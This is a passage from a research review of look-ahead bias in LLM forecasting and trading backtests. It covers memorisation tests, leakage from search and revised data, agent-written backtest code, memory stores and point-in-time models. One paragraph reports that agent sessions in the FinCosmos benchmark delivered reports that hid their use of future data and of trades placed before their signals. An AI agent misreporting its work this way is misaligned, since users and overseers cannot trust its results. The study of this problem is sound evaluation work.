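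Roy and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, using prompt templates they wrote themselves. A date within the training period does not mean that the model had seen the sentence, or even the share price it refers to. The results also do not refute the June 2026 version of LAP, which uses direct questions about the outcome and makes comparisons within one model. They are a more serious problem for a tester who hopes to delete contaminated forecasts one by one, because none of the five methods reliably identified them.

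### Events that nobody could have foreseen

A tester can check for look-ahead bias without measuring memory by choosing outcomes that no forecaster could have predicted from the information available at the time. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, define look-ahead bias as a correlation between the forecast and the surprise ε, a definition that Gao and colleagues adopted. If an outcome consists entirely of surprise, any systematic success in predicting it must come from leakage.

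The first test checks for knowledge of the pandemic in forecasts based on text that predates it. Llama 2-70B received the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and predicted each company's risks for 2020. The prompt included the date of the call and an instruction to consider only information available up to then. The term "COVID-19" did not yet exist, but it appeared in 6.8% of the answers, compared with 12.2% without the instruction. The instruction therefore suppressed almost half of the most obvious leaks, but this is little evidence of how far it suppressed less obvious ones.

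For comparison, Sarkar and Vafa ran the same test on calls from late 2018, with 2019 as the year to predict. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers for 2019 and 8.0% for 2020. When they added "supply chain" to the list, the figures were 19.7% and 26.6%. This second comparison is weaker evidence, since companies might have worried more about supply chains in late 2019 for ordinary reasons.

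The second test uses close elections to the US House of Representatives. When a race is decided by a percentage point or two, the winner is nearly a matter of chance. The model received biographies of the two leading candidates from the website Ballotpedia and an instruction to use only information from before election day. In races with margins from 0.5% to 2%, it named the winner 70–80% of the time. If any of the biographies had been edited after the vote, some of the leaked information may have come from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

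Unlike LAP, these tests require no assumption about how memory varies from one forecast to another. They require only that the event was unforeseeable, which is hard to dispute for the word "COVID-19" in 2019. But they detect only extreme cases. A model might never mention the pandemic and still rate airlines as unusually risky for 2020, so the share of answers that contain the word does not measure the share that memory affected.

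### Four checks on a currency strategy

Most researchers who backtest an LLM have no unforeseeable event to test it on, so they have to construct checks for their own task. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026), for example, GPT-4o read 174,820 economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, without their dates, and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken the relevant currency. Every month, a simulated strategy bought the two currencies with the best balance of news over a preceding period and bet against the two with the worst. For some lengths of that period, its Sharpe ratio exceeded 0.7, which is high enough to arouse suspicion. Izadyar tested for memory in four ways.

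The first check tested whether the model could tell when a release had appeared. GPT-4o guessed the year correctly about 5.7% of the time, averaged across years, compared with about 3% for random guessing among 29 years. This low accuracy is believable because a single release contains only a title and three numbers, and it makes memory of particular months an unlikely source of the profits. A rough sense of the period could still matter, but counting correct years does not measure it.

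The second compared GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, with GPT-3.5, whose data ended in September 2021. If memory helped, GPT-3.5 should do relatively worse between those dates. Izadyar found no significant change, but acknowledges that two years may be too short to detect a small one. The regression may also miss an effect of memory because it tests whether the average value of the currency index shifted. Memory would raise the index for currencies about to rise and lower it for those about to fall, which could leave the average unchanged. It is more reassuring that the two models' index values remained highly correlated.

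For the third check, Izadyar asked GPT-4o 1,000 times per case for the historical correlation between a country's inflation or unemployment and the next month's currency return. The answers varied widely, and their averages missed the true values. The model therefore cannot state the correlation, but it may still have learned the pattern from years of market commentary and apply it when it judges the news.

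The fourth check is the most informative because it tests the model's memory as a competing trading strategy. Izadyar asked GPT-4o whether each currency had strengthened or weakened in each month, supplied no economic data, and traded on the answers. This "pure hindsight portfolio" had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 up to October 2023, which shows that GPT-4o remembered a good deal about exchange rates. The portfolio did best during the 2008 financial crisis and earned little before 2008 or after the cutoff.

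The news strategy's returns were negatively related to those of the hindsight portfolio, whereas the two should have risen and fallen together if the news strategy had depended on the same memories. The news strategy also kept a significant return after Izadyar controlled for the hindsight portfolio. These results are good evidence that it was not trading on the directions that GPT-4o recalls when asked. Izadyar's conclusion that the four checks rule out look-ahead bias goes too far, because the hindsight portfolio is based only on memories that one direct question could retrieve.

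## Audits of search, data, code and stored notes

When leakage comes from outside the model's weights, a tester can often trace it to a particular web page, table, line of code or stored note.

### Date-limited web search

Backtests of forecasting systems with web access usually rely on the date limit of an ordinary search engine. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often that limit fails. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, generated 10 to 20 search queries for each, and fetched about 100 pages per question, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer), where 3 meant a major signal that allowed a strong inference.

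| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages with later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The ratings are reasonably reliable. On 134 pages that two people also labelled, the model agreed with them 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. But the shares of questions with leaks depend on how many pages a system reads, so one that opens ten pages per question would find fewer leaks than one that opens a hundred. Older questions are more exposed because publishers have had longer to update the pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the date limit was in 2021, and 27% when it was in 2025.

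To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4, which averaged fewer than five per question. In this test, the clean pages barely helped, and almost all the benefit of searching came from leakage. But the test used only questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, and it supplied the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones that would normally surround them. The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is therefore closer to a worst case than to the average amount by which date-limited search inflates accuracy.

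El Lahib and colleagues describe four mechanisms. Two appeared in the results for one question, whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, which had a date limit of 11 November 2021. One result was a missile database from 2017 that its publisher had kept updating with launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose own text contained nothing later, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

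The third mechanism is a wrong date on the page itself. For a question about NATO membership, the search returned a page that gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined in 2023. A second filter based on the dates printed on pages would have let it through. The fourth is the absence of an expected event. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which suggests the answer to a 2021 question about whether there would be one by 2024.

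Present-day search ranking can also leak information from after the cutoff date, as the search for "wuhan" showed. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited results to before 2020, an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College appeared near the top. The date became strongly associated with US politics only in January 2021.

Filtering out pages with later content can itself inflate a score. Suppose an article from 2021 argued that a merger would fail, and its publisher later added that the merger had gone through. A filter would discard the article because of the addition, so the system in the replay would never read the mistaken argument that a forecaster in 2021 would have read. Paleka and colleagues therefore prefer a stored collection of dated pages, and El Lahib and colleagues also recommend one. A present-day search engine could still bring hindsight into the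 ranking of those pages. Simple word matching or an older ranking model would avoid this, but would probably give worse results.

### Questions whose selection gives away the answer

Paleka and colleagues use the term logical leakage for cases where the way a tester selected the questions reveals their answers. One dataset they examined contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only after 2035, so if it resolved by January 2024, the answer must be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in a second dataset were trivial to answer for the same reason.

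An invented example shows how this affects scores. A forecasting site has 100 questions about whether something will happen before 2036. Five of the events happen in the first year, and 40 happen by the deadline. A tester who collects the resolved questions after one year gets five, all with the answer "yes". On these five, a sensible forecaster who gave every event a probability of 0.4 has a Brier score of 0.36, while a system that answers 0.95 whenever the deadline is distant scores 0.0025. On all 100 questions, the forecaster would score 0.24 and the system 0.54. The backtest ranks them in the wrong order, although no document has leaked and neither remembers any outcomes. The system may answer this way because it detected the backtest, or because its developer tuned it on questions selected in the same way.

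Writing questions from news reports after the event causes a similar problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. They found that even weak classifiers could answer its yes-or-no questions with more than 80% accuracy.

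Their remedy for early resolution is to keep a question only if the tester could by now have verified every possible answer. The Sudan question won't meet this condition until 2036, but a question about economic growth in 2023 already does.

### Revised figures and overlapping dates

Revised figures can greatly change a backtest's results. In *A subscriber caught our backtest using data from the future* (2026), BestFolio, a company that publishes investment strategies, describes its own error. The strategy it tested chose between risky and safer assets using a leading indicator from the OECD, an international economic organisation. After each monthly release, the OECD re-estimates the trend and reissues the indicator's whole history. The backtest never used a figure before its release date, but for every past month it used today's revised value instead of the value available at the time.

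BestFolio replayed the period since 2018 with the figures as first published. The Sharpe ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.82, and the worst loss from a peak grew from 11% to 34%. The signal to take or avoid risk differed in only 19% of months, but those months included the crash of 2020. The strategy avoided the crash when it used the revised figures but stayed invested throughout when it used the original ones. This is a single strategy without an LLM, and few statistics have their entire history revised every month. But an LLM agent that downloads today's table would make the same mistake. Correcting the table would not remove the mixture of first and revised figures that Crane and colleagues found in a model's memory.

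Another data error arises when a tester, or an agent, checks a prediction model on randomly chosen days after fitting it on the others. Everesteer had AI agents build models to rank futures contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026), 28 runs used randomly chosen days for this check. In 26 of them, the score, a rank correlation, was more than 0.2 higher than in private tests on later periods. In 115 runs that used later days for the check, the median score was 0.009 below the private result.

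The random split fails because the 20-day returns of two neighbouring days share 19 days. If an agent sets aside a random fifth of the days, about 96% of them have at least one direct neighbour in the training data, so the model has already learned from most of the same price movement. With a chronological split, the overlap occurs only at the boundary, and a gap between the two groups of days removes it. When the instructions required such a gap, no run's own score was more than 0.049 above the private result.

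The agents could not have recognised a contract or a date by name, because Everesteer had hidden both. *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), which describes a dataset of this design, warns that an agent's own validation can still leak within the training data. The private tests were unaffected, so only the agents' estimates of their own models were inflated. A user without a private test would have had only those estimates.

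A chronological split does not guarantee a clean test either. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) started with a correct backtest of US and Chinese shares, in which a model uses data up to one day's close and trades at the next day's opening price. They then broke one rule at a time while keeping the chronological split. The prediction models ranged from a simple momentum rule to neural networks, and none was an LLM. The correct backtest had Sharpe ratios between −0.20 and 0.93 after trading costs.

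Two of the five errors had very large effects. One replaced averages over past days with averages centred on the current day, which include later days. For a linear model on US shares, this raised the ratio from 0.68 to about 20. The other used a day's full price record, including its high, low and close, to trade at that day's opening price, and its effect was slightly larger. The remaining three errors changed the ratio by between −0.31 and +0.48. One of these, rescaling features over the whole sample, often appears in lists of backtesting faults but may matter less than that suggests.

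A Sharpe ratio of 20 is implausible, so an error that produces one is likely to be caught. An error that raises the ratio from 0.5 to 0.9 is easier to miss, and BestFolio's error was about that size.

### Errors in code that agents write

LLM agents increasingly find their own data and write their own backtests. *FinCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to the as-of date when nobody enforces it. A simulated investor made a vague request for a trading strategy and revealed details only when asked. The agent had to find data on the web, build a backtest that used no data from after the as-of date, and deliver the results as files, which programs checked. The four agents included Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and each had 30 sessions. A model without tools had another 30.

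None of the 150 sessions passed every check. Of the 120 agent sessions, 55 kept all data within the date limit, and 63 passed the check that every trade came after the date of its signal. Codex kept to the date limit in 24 of its 30 sessions, and no other agent did so in more than 11.

A session can fail these checks without looking ahead, because one that delivers nothing to check also fails. This is why the model without tools passed neither check in any session. Most agent turns also ran into a five-minute time limit. More worryingly, of the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor, 15 used data from after the date limit or filled trades before their signals, by the paper's count, and nothing in the reports revealed this. Counting only the checks that an LLM judge decides from the conversation and the report, Cao and colleagues found that 17 of the 35 would have passed.

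A second agent that reviews the code may miss the error too. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *AQuA*. In an early version of their system, one agent wrote features for a trading model and another checked them for look-ahead bias. One feature was meant to show how much of a normal day's trading had already taken place, but the code divided the volume traded since the opening by the current day's total, which nobody knows before the close. The reviewing agent approved it. If two million shares have changed hands by 11:00, the feature is 0.5 on a day that ends with four million and 0.2 on a day that ends with ten million. The feature therefore gave the model information at 11:00 about trading volume later that day.

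Guo and colleagues became suspicious because the feature improved the model's predictions far more than comparable features did, and the advantage disappeared when they split the data again cleanly. A person then found the error. Guo and colleagues think the reviewer made the same mistake as the code's author, judging what the feature was for without tracing which data the code read. Their agents now combine ready-made operations instead of writing such code. Each operation reads only data up to the current moment, so no combination can look ahead as long as the operations and the timestamps are correct.

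Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, tested LLM reviewers more systematically. They built 48 pairs of backtests, each with a flawed and a clean version that differed in one methodological detail. DeepSeek V4 Flash, asked to find problems in the code without a list of possible flaws, caught 35 of the 48 flawed versions but also flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones, often objecting to the lines that prevented leakage. It caught all six plain look-ahead errors, but only one of six cases in which the code prepared the data using the full sample. AQuA's error was similar because it was also hidden in a routine calculation.

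When given a list of flaws and warned that many backtests are clean, the same model caught every flawed version and flagged no clean ones. GPT-4o mini, an older model, still flagged 38 clean versions under the same instructions. The flaws were artificial and all appeared on the list, so the first model's perfect score does not mean it would catch an unfamiliar error.

Look-ahead errors can also spread through shared code. *AutoScientist-Quant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports two in evaluation code that earlier papers on trading agents had used. One was calculating accuracy over the full sample instead of only the test period. The other was a faulty filter that scored models on their training data. The earlier systems also gave their agents feedback from the final test period, so a search can overfit by selecting whatever happens to work there.

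Running the code can reveal errors that reading it does not. For example, a tester can apply Fonseca's condition of two histories by cutting off the data at a chosen day and rerunning the system. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) points out that this check can miss leaks that last only one evening, such as when software matches news to prices by calendar date and so includes items published after the close. The check detects such a leak only if the cut falls on a day when the agent makes a decision. If the agent decides every fifth day and the tester picks four days at random, the chance of missing every decision day is about 41%. The tester should therefore cut the data on decision days.

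### Notes carried from one replay to another

Guo and colleagues warn that a leak in code can affect later runs. If the leak produces a high score, the software may store the experiment as a success, and later runs will build on it. Stored notes can also contain outcomes directly. Xia and colleagues mention several designs that store notes, including Reflexion and FinAgent. Reflexion keeps failed attempts as lessons. FinAgent controls dates mainly through instructions in the prompt rather than rules in the database.

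In the example of 30 June 2023, the tester first replays the whole of 2023. On 30 June the system gives a probability of 0.6 that the share price will be higher at the end of September, and buys a small amount. The price rises, and on 2 October the software records the profit in its trade log. It also prompts the model for a reflection, which it stores: "Position too small. August results were strong." The tester then improves the prompt, sets the clock back to January and starts again without emptying the store.

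When the second replay reaches 30 June, the software searches the store for similar past situations. The closest match is the same company on the same day, so the search returns that reflection first. A better search makes this leak more likely. The model now answers 0.9, and its Brier score on this question improves from 0.16 to 0.01. The tester may credit the new prompt for the improvement or conclude that the agent has learned from experience.

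A date filter on the store helps only if each note is filed under the date of the latest information in it. The reflection concerns a trade of 30 June but contains information from October, so it will pass the filter if the software files it under the date of the trade. The outcome embargo proposed by Xia and colleagues must cover the reflection as well as the recorded profit, because both reveal the result. Dates are hardest to assign to general lessons. "Buy this industry before the summer results" contains no outcome or date, but the model would not have written it without information about what happened in August.

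Cached answers can leak later information even without any reflection. To save money, software may store the model's answer to a question and return it when the same question comes up again. If the system asked about the company's prospects on 15 September in the first replay, and the cache identifies questions only by their wording, a later replay that asks the same question in June will get the September answer. A shared search index causes the same problem when several replays run at once. A replay that has reached September adds that month's articles, and another still in June can find them.

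No published study appears to have measured how much such notes inflate a trading agent's backtest results. *LiveMACE* (2026) compares paired trading accounts with and without memory in the same market conditions, which tests whether memory is useful, not whether it leaks future information. In one pair, Qwen3-Max earned 0.33% with memory and 6.83% without it.

The closest measurement comes from data discovery, the task of finding the right dataset for a query. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) tested a system that reuses records of earlier searches. When its memory held only records that existed at the time of each query, it lowered recall, the share of relevant datasets found, in all 12 settings, by 6.6 to 14.4 percentage points. When the memory also held records of later searches, the drop was 33–48% smaller. At 40%, for example, a 10-point drop would shrink to 6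 points. The study used a deliberately simple memory, so the percentages may not apply to trading agents, but they show that leaked later records can make a harmful component look less harmful than it is.

A tester can avoid all of this by starting every replay with an empty store, cache and index. If the design needs notes from earlier runs, the tester can replay June once with the old store and once with an empty one to see whether the notes affect the decision. The notes may also contain legitimate lessons, so the tester has to read the ones that changed the answer.

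### Auditing a forecast claim by claim

Another approach is to check the reasons a model gives, however the information reached it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, have an LLM split the written explanation of a forecast into single factual claims. A claim is leaked if the public could not have known it until after the as-of date.

The method sorts claims into nine categories. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of judges on the US Supreme Court, count as safe. Statements of the outcome or its consequences count as leaked. The other five categories, which include events, measurements and publications, need a date. A model first judges whether the stated date is plausible, and doubtful claims are checked with a web search for the earliest reliable source. A vague date is treated as the last day of its period, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.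 This catches more leaks, but it can also wrongly count a fact as leaked if it was already public in March 2023.

A leaked claim matters only if it affects the forecast, so each claim gets a weight called a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The model forecasts again with different subsets of the claims, and a claim's weight is its average effect over all the orders in which the claims could be added. Suppose the prediction score is 0.5 with no claims, 0.6 with claim A, 0.8 with claim B and 0.8 with both. A adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its weight is 0.05. B adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its weight is 0.25. If only B is leaked, the leaked share is 0.25 out of 0.30, or 83%. (The full formula uses absolute values, because some claims lower the score.)

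One question was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with an as-of date of 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B gave seven claims. Three mentioned a settlement with the US financial regulator and dated it to late August, but the search found that the correct date was 29 September. A fourth stated the $20 million fine, which answers the question. The leaked share was 46%. The classifier also wrongly treated three events from August as timeless facts and did not check their dates. These events did precede the as-of date, but a later event with the same label would have been missed.

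Zhang, Chen and Stadie applied the method to forecasts by Qwen3.5-35B, Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 2,769 yes-or-no questions. The older 1,942 questions had resolved before all three models' knowledge cutoffs, and the other 827 resolved after them. One of the four set-ups they compared, TimeSPEC, combines date-limited search with a check of every claim. It searches again to replace any leaked claims, and the model then makes a final forecast from the approved claims alone.

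| Set-up | Leaked share, older questions | Leaked share, newer questions | Brier score, Qwen3.5-35B, older questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction only | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% | 0.195 |
| Claim check without search | 0.8–1.7% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.201 |
| Search without claim check | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% | 0.161 |

Results on the newer questions confirm that date-limited search leaks. The models could not remember the outcomes of these questions, and the leaked share was close to zero until they could search. With search, the leaked share was oddly higher on the newer questions than on the older ones, where memory could also contribute. The two groups came from different collections, so their figures cannot be used to compare search and memory directly.

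For Qwen3.5-35B, TimeSPEC kept about two-thirds of the improvement that came with search. This part may reflect legitimate evidence, but the method cannot prove it, because it audits only what the model writes down. Li, Wang and colleagues found that models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events, even when their scores showed signs of memory. The Shapley weights also largely miss a remembered outcome that the model does not state, because it is present in every subset of claims, including the empty one, and mostly cancels out when the method compares them. Zhang, Chen and Stadie acknowledge that the model that makes TimeSPEC's final forecast still has its memory. Removing it would require a change in training.

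In three smaller tests with Qwen3.5-35B, the effect depended on the task. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, all four set-ups performed about equally well, probably because the arguments and precedents were public before the decisions. On basketball salaries, search without a claim check had an accuracy of 0.889, with 62% of the weight on leaked claims, while TimeSPEC had an accuracy of 0.695.

In the third test, the model had to rank shares as of 1 December 2019 by their return over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. It scored 0.704 with only an instruction about the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where 0.5 is chance. In one case it ranked five healthcare companies perfectly, with Moderna first, and cited the pandemic and Moderna's vaccine. The claim check without search removed the three most explicit claims about these events but left two vaguer ones, one of which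 mentioned a "vaccine development catalyst". Moderna stayed first, and only two of the other companies changed places.

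## Models with controlled training data or suppressed memory

Checking a model's written claims does not remove its memory of outcomes. Researchers who train their own model can choose which outcomes it is trained on, so they can measure how a known amount of leakage affects its score.

### Outcomes planted in one of two twins

Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, using April 2026 as an artificial cutoff. They took 988 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, that had resolved before the cutoff and that the model did not already answer correctly with confidence. Another LLM wrote short documents about the questions in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries and analysts' notes. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens, mostly Wikipedia text, with the documents mixed in. The documents for one copy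 stated what had happened, while those for the other matched them in topic, source and length but left out the outcome.

The researchers randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. On questions with none, the twins' Brier scores differed by 0.003, well within the margin of error. For the twin trained on the outcomes, one document improved the score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. Recency cannot explain this improvement, because both twins were trained on the same background. That background also helped, since the twin without outcomes beat the original model by 0.036 on these topics. This experiment is the strongest evidence that outcomes in training text inflate measured performance, because the researchers added the outcomes themselves. Most of the studies described so far inferred the effect of memory from models whose training text they did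 not control.

Under the convex-pull law, inflation grows with the loss the model would have had without leakage, so most of it should fall on hard questions. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by the error of the twin without outcomes. With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.010 in the easiest fifth and 0.128 in the hardest. The law still predicted too much inflation in the hardest fifth, where the forecasts had moved only about 16% of the way to the outcome, compared with about half of the way in the three easier fifths. Sixty-four documents were apparently too few to overturn a forecast that was confidently wrong.

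Zhang and Stadie acknowledge a weakness in this sorting. A question lands in the hardest group because the clean twin scored badly on it, and the same score then enters the comparison, so chance errors alone would widen the difference in that group. They therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. The inflation was then 0.068 in the most certain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the most uncertain third. They stress that the law again fits the first two groups and overshoots in the last, but the inflation is no longer concentrated in one group. A tester therefore cannot find the most inflated questions in a backtest by looking for those that seemed uncertain at the time.

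The planted outcomes also changed forecasts on unrelated questions. Since 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the twin trained on them gave "yes" an average probability almost 0.10 lower, even on questions without documents. This barely worsened the Brier score before the artificial cutoff, because most answers there were "no". After the cutoff, "yes" was more common and the score worsened by 0.028. This spillover helps explain why the jump at the cutoff (0.052) exceeded the average inflation per question (0.024).

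These effects may be larger or smaller in commercial models. Zhang and Stadie used one base model and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. Their documents stated the outcome outright, whereas real training text may mention it once in passing or report only its consequences. Nobody knows how many documents about a typical backtest question are in a commercial model's training text.

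To check whether the pattern also holds when the leaked text is part of a model's original training, Zhang and Stadie reanalysed published results for Hubble, a suite of models that Wei and co-authors trained from scratch. One member of each pair had benchmark questions and answers copied into its training text up to 256 times. For the models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, the gain in accuracy was as follows:

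| Copies in the training text | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The gain from one copy of a question is too small to distinguish from zero, but sixteen copies among 500 billion tokens raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Other text therefore does not dilute such memories much. The Hubble questions have no dates, though, and the models saw them together with their answers. The results therefore measure copying, and do not show how much a model gains from the indirect coverage that surrounds a share price or an election.

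### Models whose training text stops at a date

A point-in-time model avoids leakage through the weights because its training data excludes text written after a cutoff date. Testers need a series of these models with different cutoffs so that, for example, they can test news from 2016 on a model whose training text stops at the end of 2015.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), by He, Lv, Manela and Wu, introduced two such series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 onwards. Only ChronoGPT can generate text, and it has about 1.5 billion parameters. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), by Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, presents models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, roughly 140 times as much text as ChronoGPT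 was trained on.

The last two series use the same web collection in different ways. DatedGPT trained every model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, so the 2013 and 2024 versions had equal amounts of training text. Kelly and colleagues trained a single model on the collection in date order and saved a copy after each year's text. This takes much less compute than twelve separate runs, but the copies differ in both cutoff and amount of training text, because the early ones were trained on less.

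Later text can still enter the training data if documents are misdated. Web snapshots offer some protection. DatedGPT's text comes from copies of pages that a crawler saved in each year, and a copy saved in 2015 cannot contain a sentence that the publisher added in 2018.

Yan and Tang, in a *DatedGPT* poster, also checked the finished models for text from after their cutoffs. They gave each yearly version the start of a sentence about the winner of the 2020 US presidential election and measured the probability of "Joe Biden". They did the same for "COVID" with a prompt about a top concern of the US economy in 2020. The 2020 model gave probabilities of 0.383 and 0.264, respectively. The second prompt is the better test, because a model with a 2018 cutoff could reasonably give Biden some chance but should never have seen the word "COVID" in its training data. But two famous events can reveal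 only gross contamination. A set of dated facts such as FinDendro, by Qian and colleagues, would test for many more, although a model too weak to recall facts from before its cutoff would also pass.

Teaching a model to follow instructions can also introduce later knowledge, because the example answers used for this are recent. Kelly and colleagues removed examples that refer to real events after the cutoff, which reduced their six datasets from about 742,000 examples to 660,000. More than half of the examples they trained on concern formatting rules, code or mathematics, where hindsight matters little. Still, a filter that looks for events would miss examples that reflect later knowledge without mentioning an event.

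### What these models predict

He et al. used their models to predict share returns from news and concluded that look-ahead bias has a modest effect on this task. In a similar comparison, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 for a trading strategy based on ChronoGPT-Instruct, an instruction-following version of ChronoGPT, and 1.76 for one based on an ordinary model. The paper concludes that at least 54% of the predictability (0.95/1.76) remains without leakage.

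The other 46% is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to a mixture of look-ahead bias and differences in ability, since the ordinary models in the comparison are up to twice as large and trained on far more text. If a clean model as able as the ordinary one would have reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.60, look-ahead bias would account for 0.16 of the gap and the difference in ability for the other 0.65. If such a model would have reached only 1.00, look-ahead bias would account for 0.76. The two reported Sharpe ratios are equally consistent with both cases. The full gap of 0.81 is still a rough upper limit on the effect of look-ahead bias, provided that the smaller model is no better at the task and that chance did not favour either model.

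Comparing models from the same family removes much of the difference in ability. *DatedGPT* reports that its models earned 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) more per standard deviation of the forecast when their training text extended past the date they were predicting. The t-statistic was 10.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that even models with 1.3 billion parameters benefit from later text. But the models with later cutoffs are also slightly better in general. On three standard tests of reasoning and science knowledge, the 2024 version averaged 54.8% and the 2013 version 50.6%, although both were trained on the same number of tokens. Part of that difference may also be leakage, because the tests were published in 2018 and 2019 and later web crawls could contain their questions.

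Kelly and colleagues found no such benefit. They took the embedding of each news article from 2014 to May 2020, the 4,096 numbers that represent it inside the model, and fitted a rule that turns embeddings into a portfolio, without asking the models for forecasts. Portfolios from the 4-billion-parameter models had Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, against roughly 0.7 for ChronoGPT. Versions trained on text up to 2024 did about as well as the clean ones. The portfolio from the clean model with instruction training earned more than 11% a year that exposure to either portfolio from the 2024 versions could not explain.

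They suggest that training a model to predict the next token in later text does not necessarily make its representations of old news more useful for predicting returns. The way they extract the forecast may also matter. A model that is asked whether Kodak will rise can answer from memory. An embedding contains no such answer, and the rule fitted to the embeddings can use a memory only if it appears in the same form across many companies. Their result therefore does not contradict the DatedGPT finding, and it is weak evidence that a system that asks an LLM to buy or sell is free of look-ahead bias. The Sharpe ratios are also imprecise, since a ratio of 1.0 estimated from 77 monthly returns has a standard error of about 0.4.

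On seven tests of common sense and language, the largest model from Kelly and colleagues averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma-3-4B, which is the same size, and 58.5% for the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. On one set of easy science questions, it trailed Gemma-3-4B by 27 points. These results are less encouraging than the paper's conclusion that eliminating look-ahead bias sacrifices very little performance. All of these models are also much smaller than those companies would now use as trading or forecasting agents. A point-in-time model can show that old news contains a signal, but it cannot substitute for a frontier model whose own backtest is in doubt.

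*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys both point-in-time models and entity neutering, which masks and rewrites a text until an LLM can no longer identify the company. It illustrates both methods by predicting share returns from news, and treats the importance of look-ahead bias as an empirical question for each application. Neutering lets the tester keep the strongest model but removes evidence from the text, while a point-in-time model gets the full text but may be too weak to use it. A signal that survives both methods is unlikely to come from memory, but a signal that disappears under both is harder to interpret, because the cause could be missing evidence in one test and a weaker model in the other.

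Which remedy is usable often depends on the task. Neutering suits short news items but is a poor choice when the company's identity is evidence, as in Wu and colleagues' credit-rating forecasts. Point-in-time models handle long inputs poorly. The one by Kelly and colleagues reads at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, which is much shorter than most earnings calls.

### Suppressing memory in an existing model

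Other methods keep the capable model and try to stop it from using what it has memorized. If its backtest return then falls, the method may have removed memory or simply damaged the model. Zhang and Stadie's twin models could help distinguish these cases, because only one twin was trained on the outcomes. A method that works should reduce that twin's performance to the level of the other twin without changing the other twin's forecasts.

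#### Two small auxiliary models

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's output with two small ones. Before an LLM picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. One small model is trained on text to forget, such as everything after 2010, and the other on text to retain. The adjusted logits are:

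large model + α × (retain model − forget model)

The tester sets the strength α. Suppose the large model's logit for "up" is 2.0 above its logit for "down", which gives "up" a probability of 88% if these are the only options. The forget model has a gap of 1.5 in the same direction, and the retain model has none. With α = 1, the large model's gap shrinks to 0.5 and the probability of "up" falls to 62%. If the two small models have the same logits, the large model's probabilities don't change. A second variant bans the tokens whose logits differ most between the two small models.

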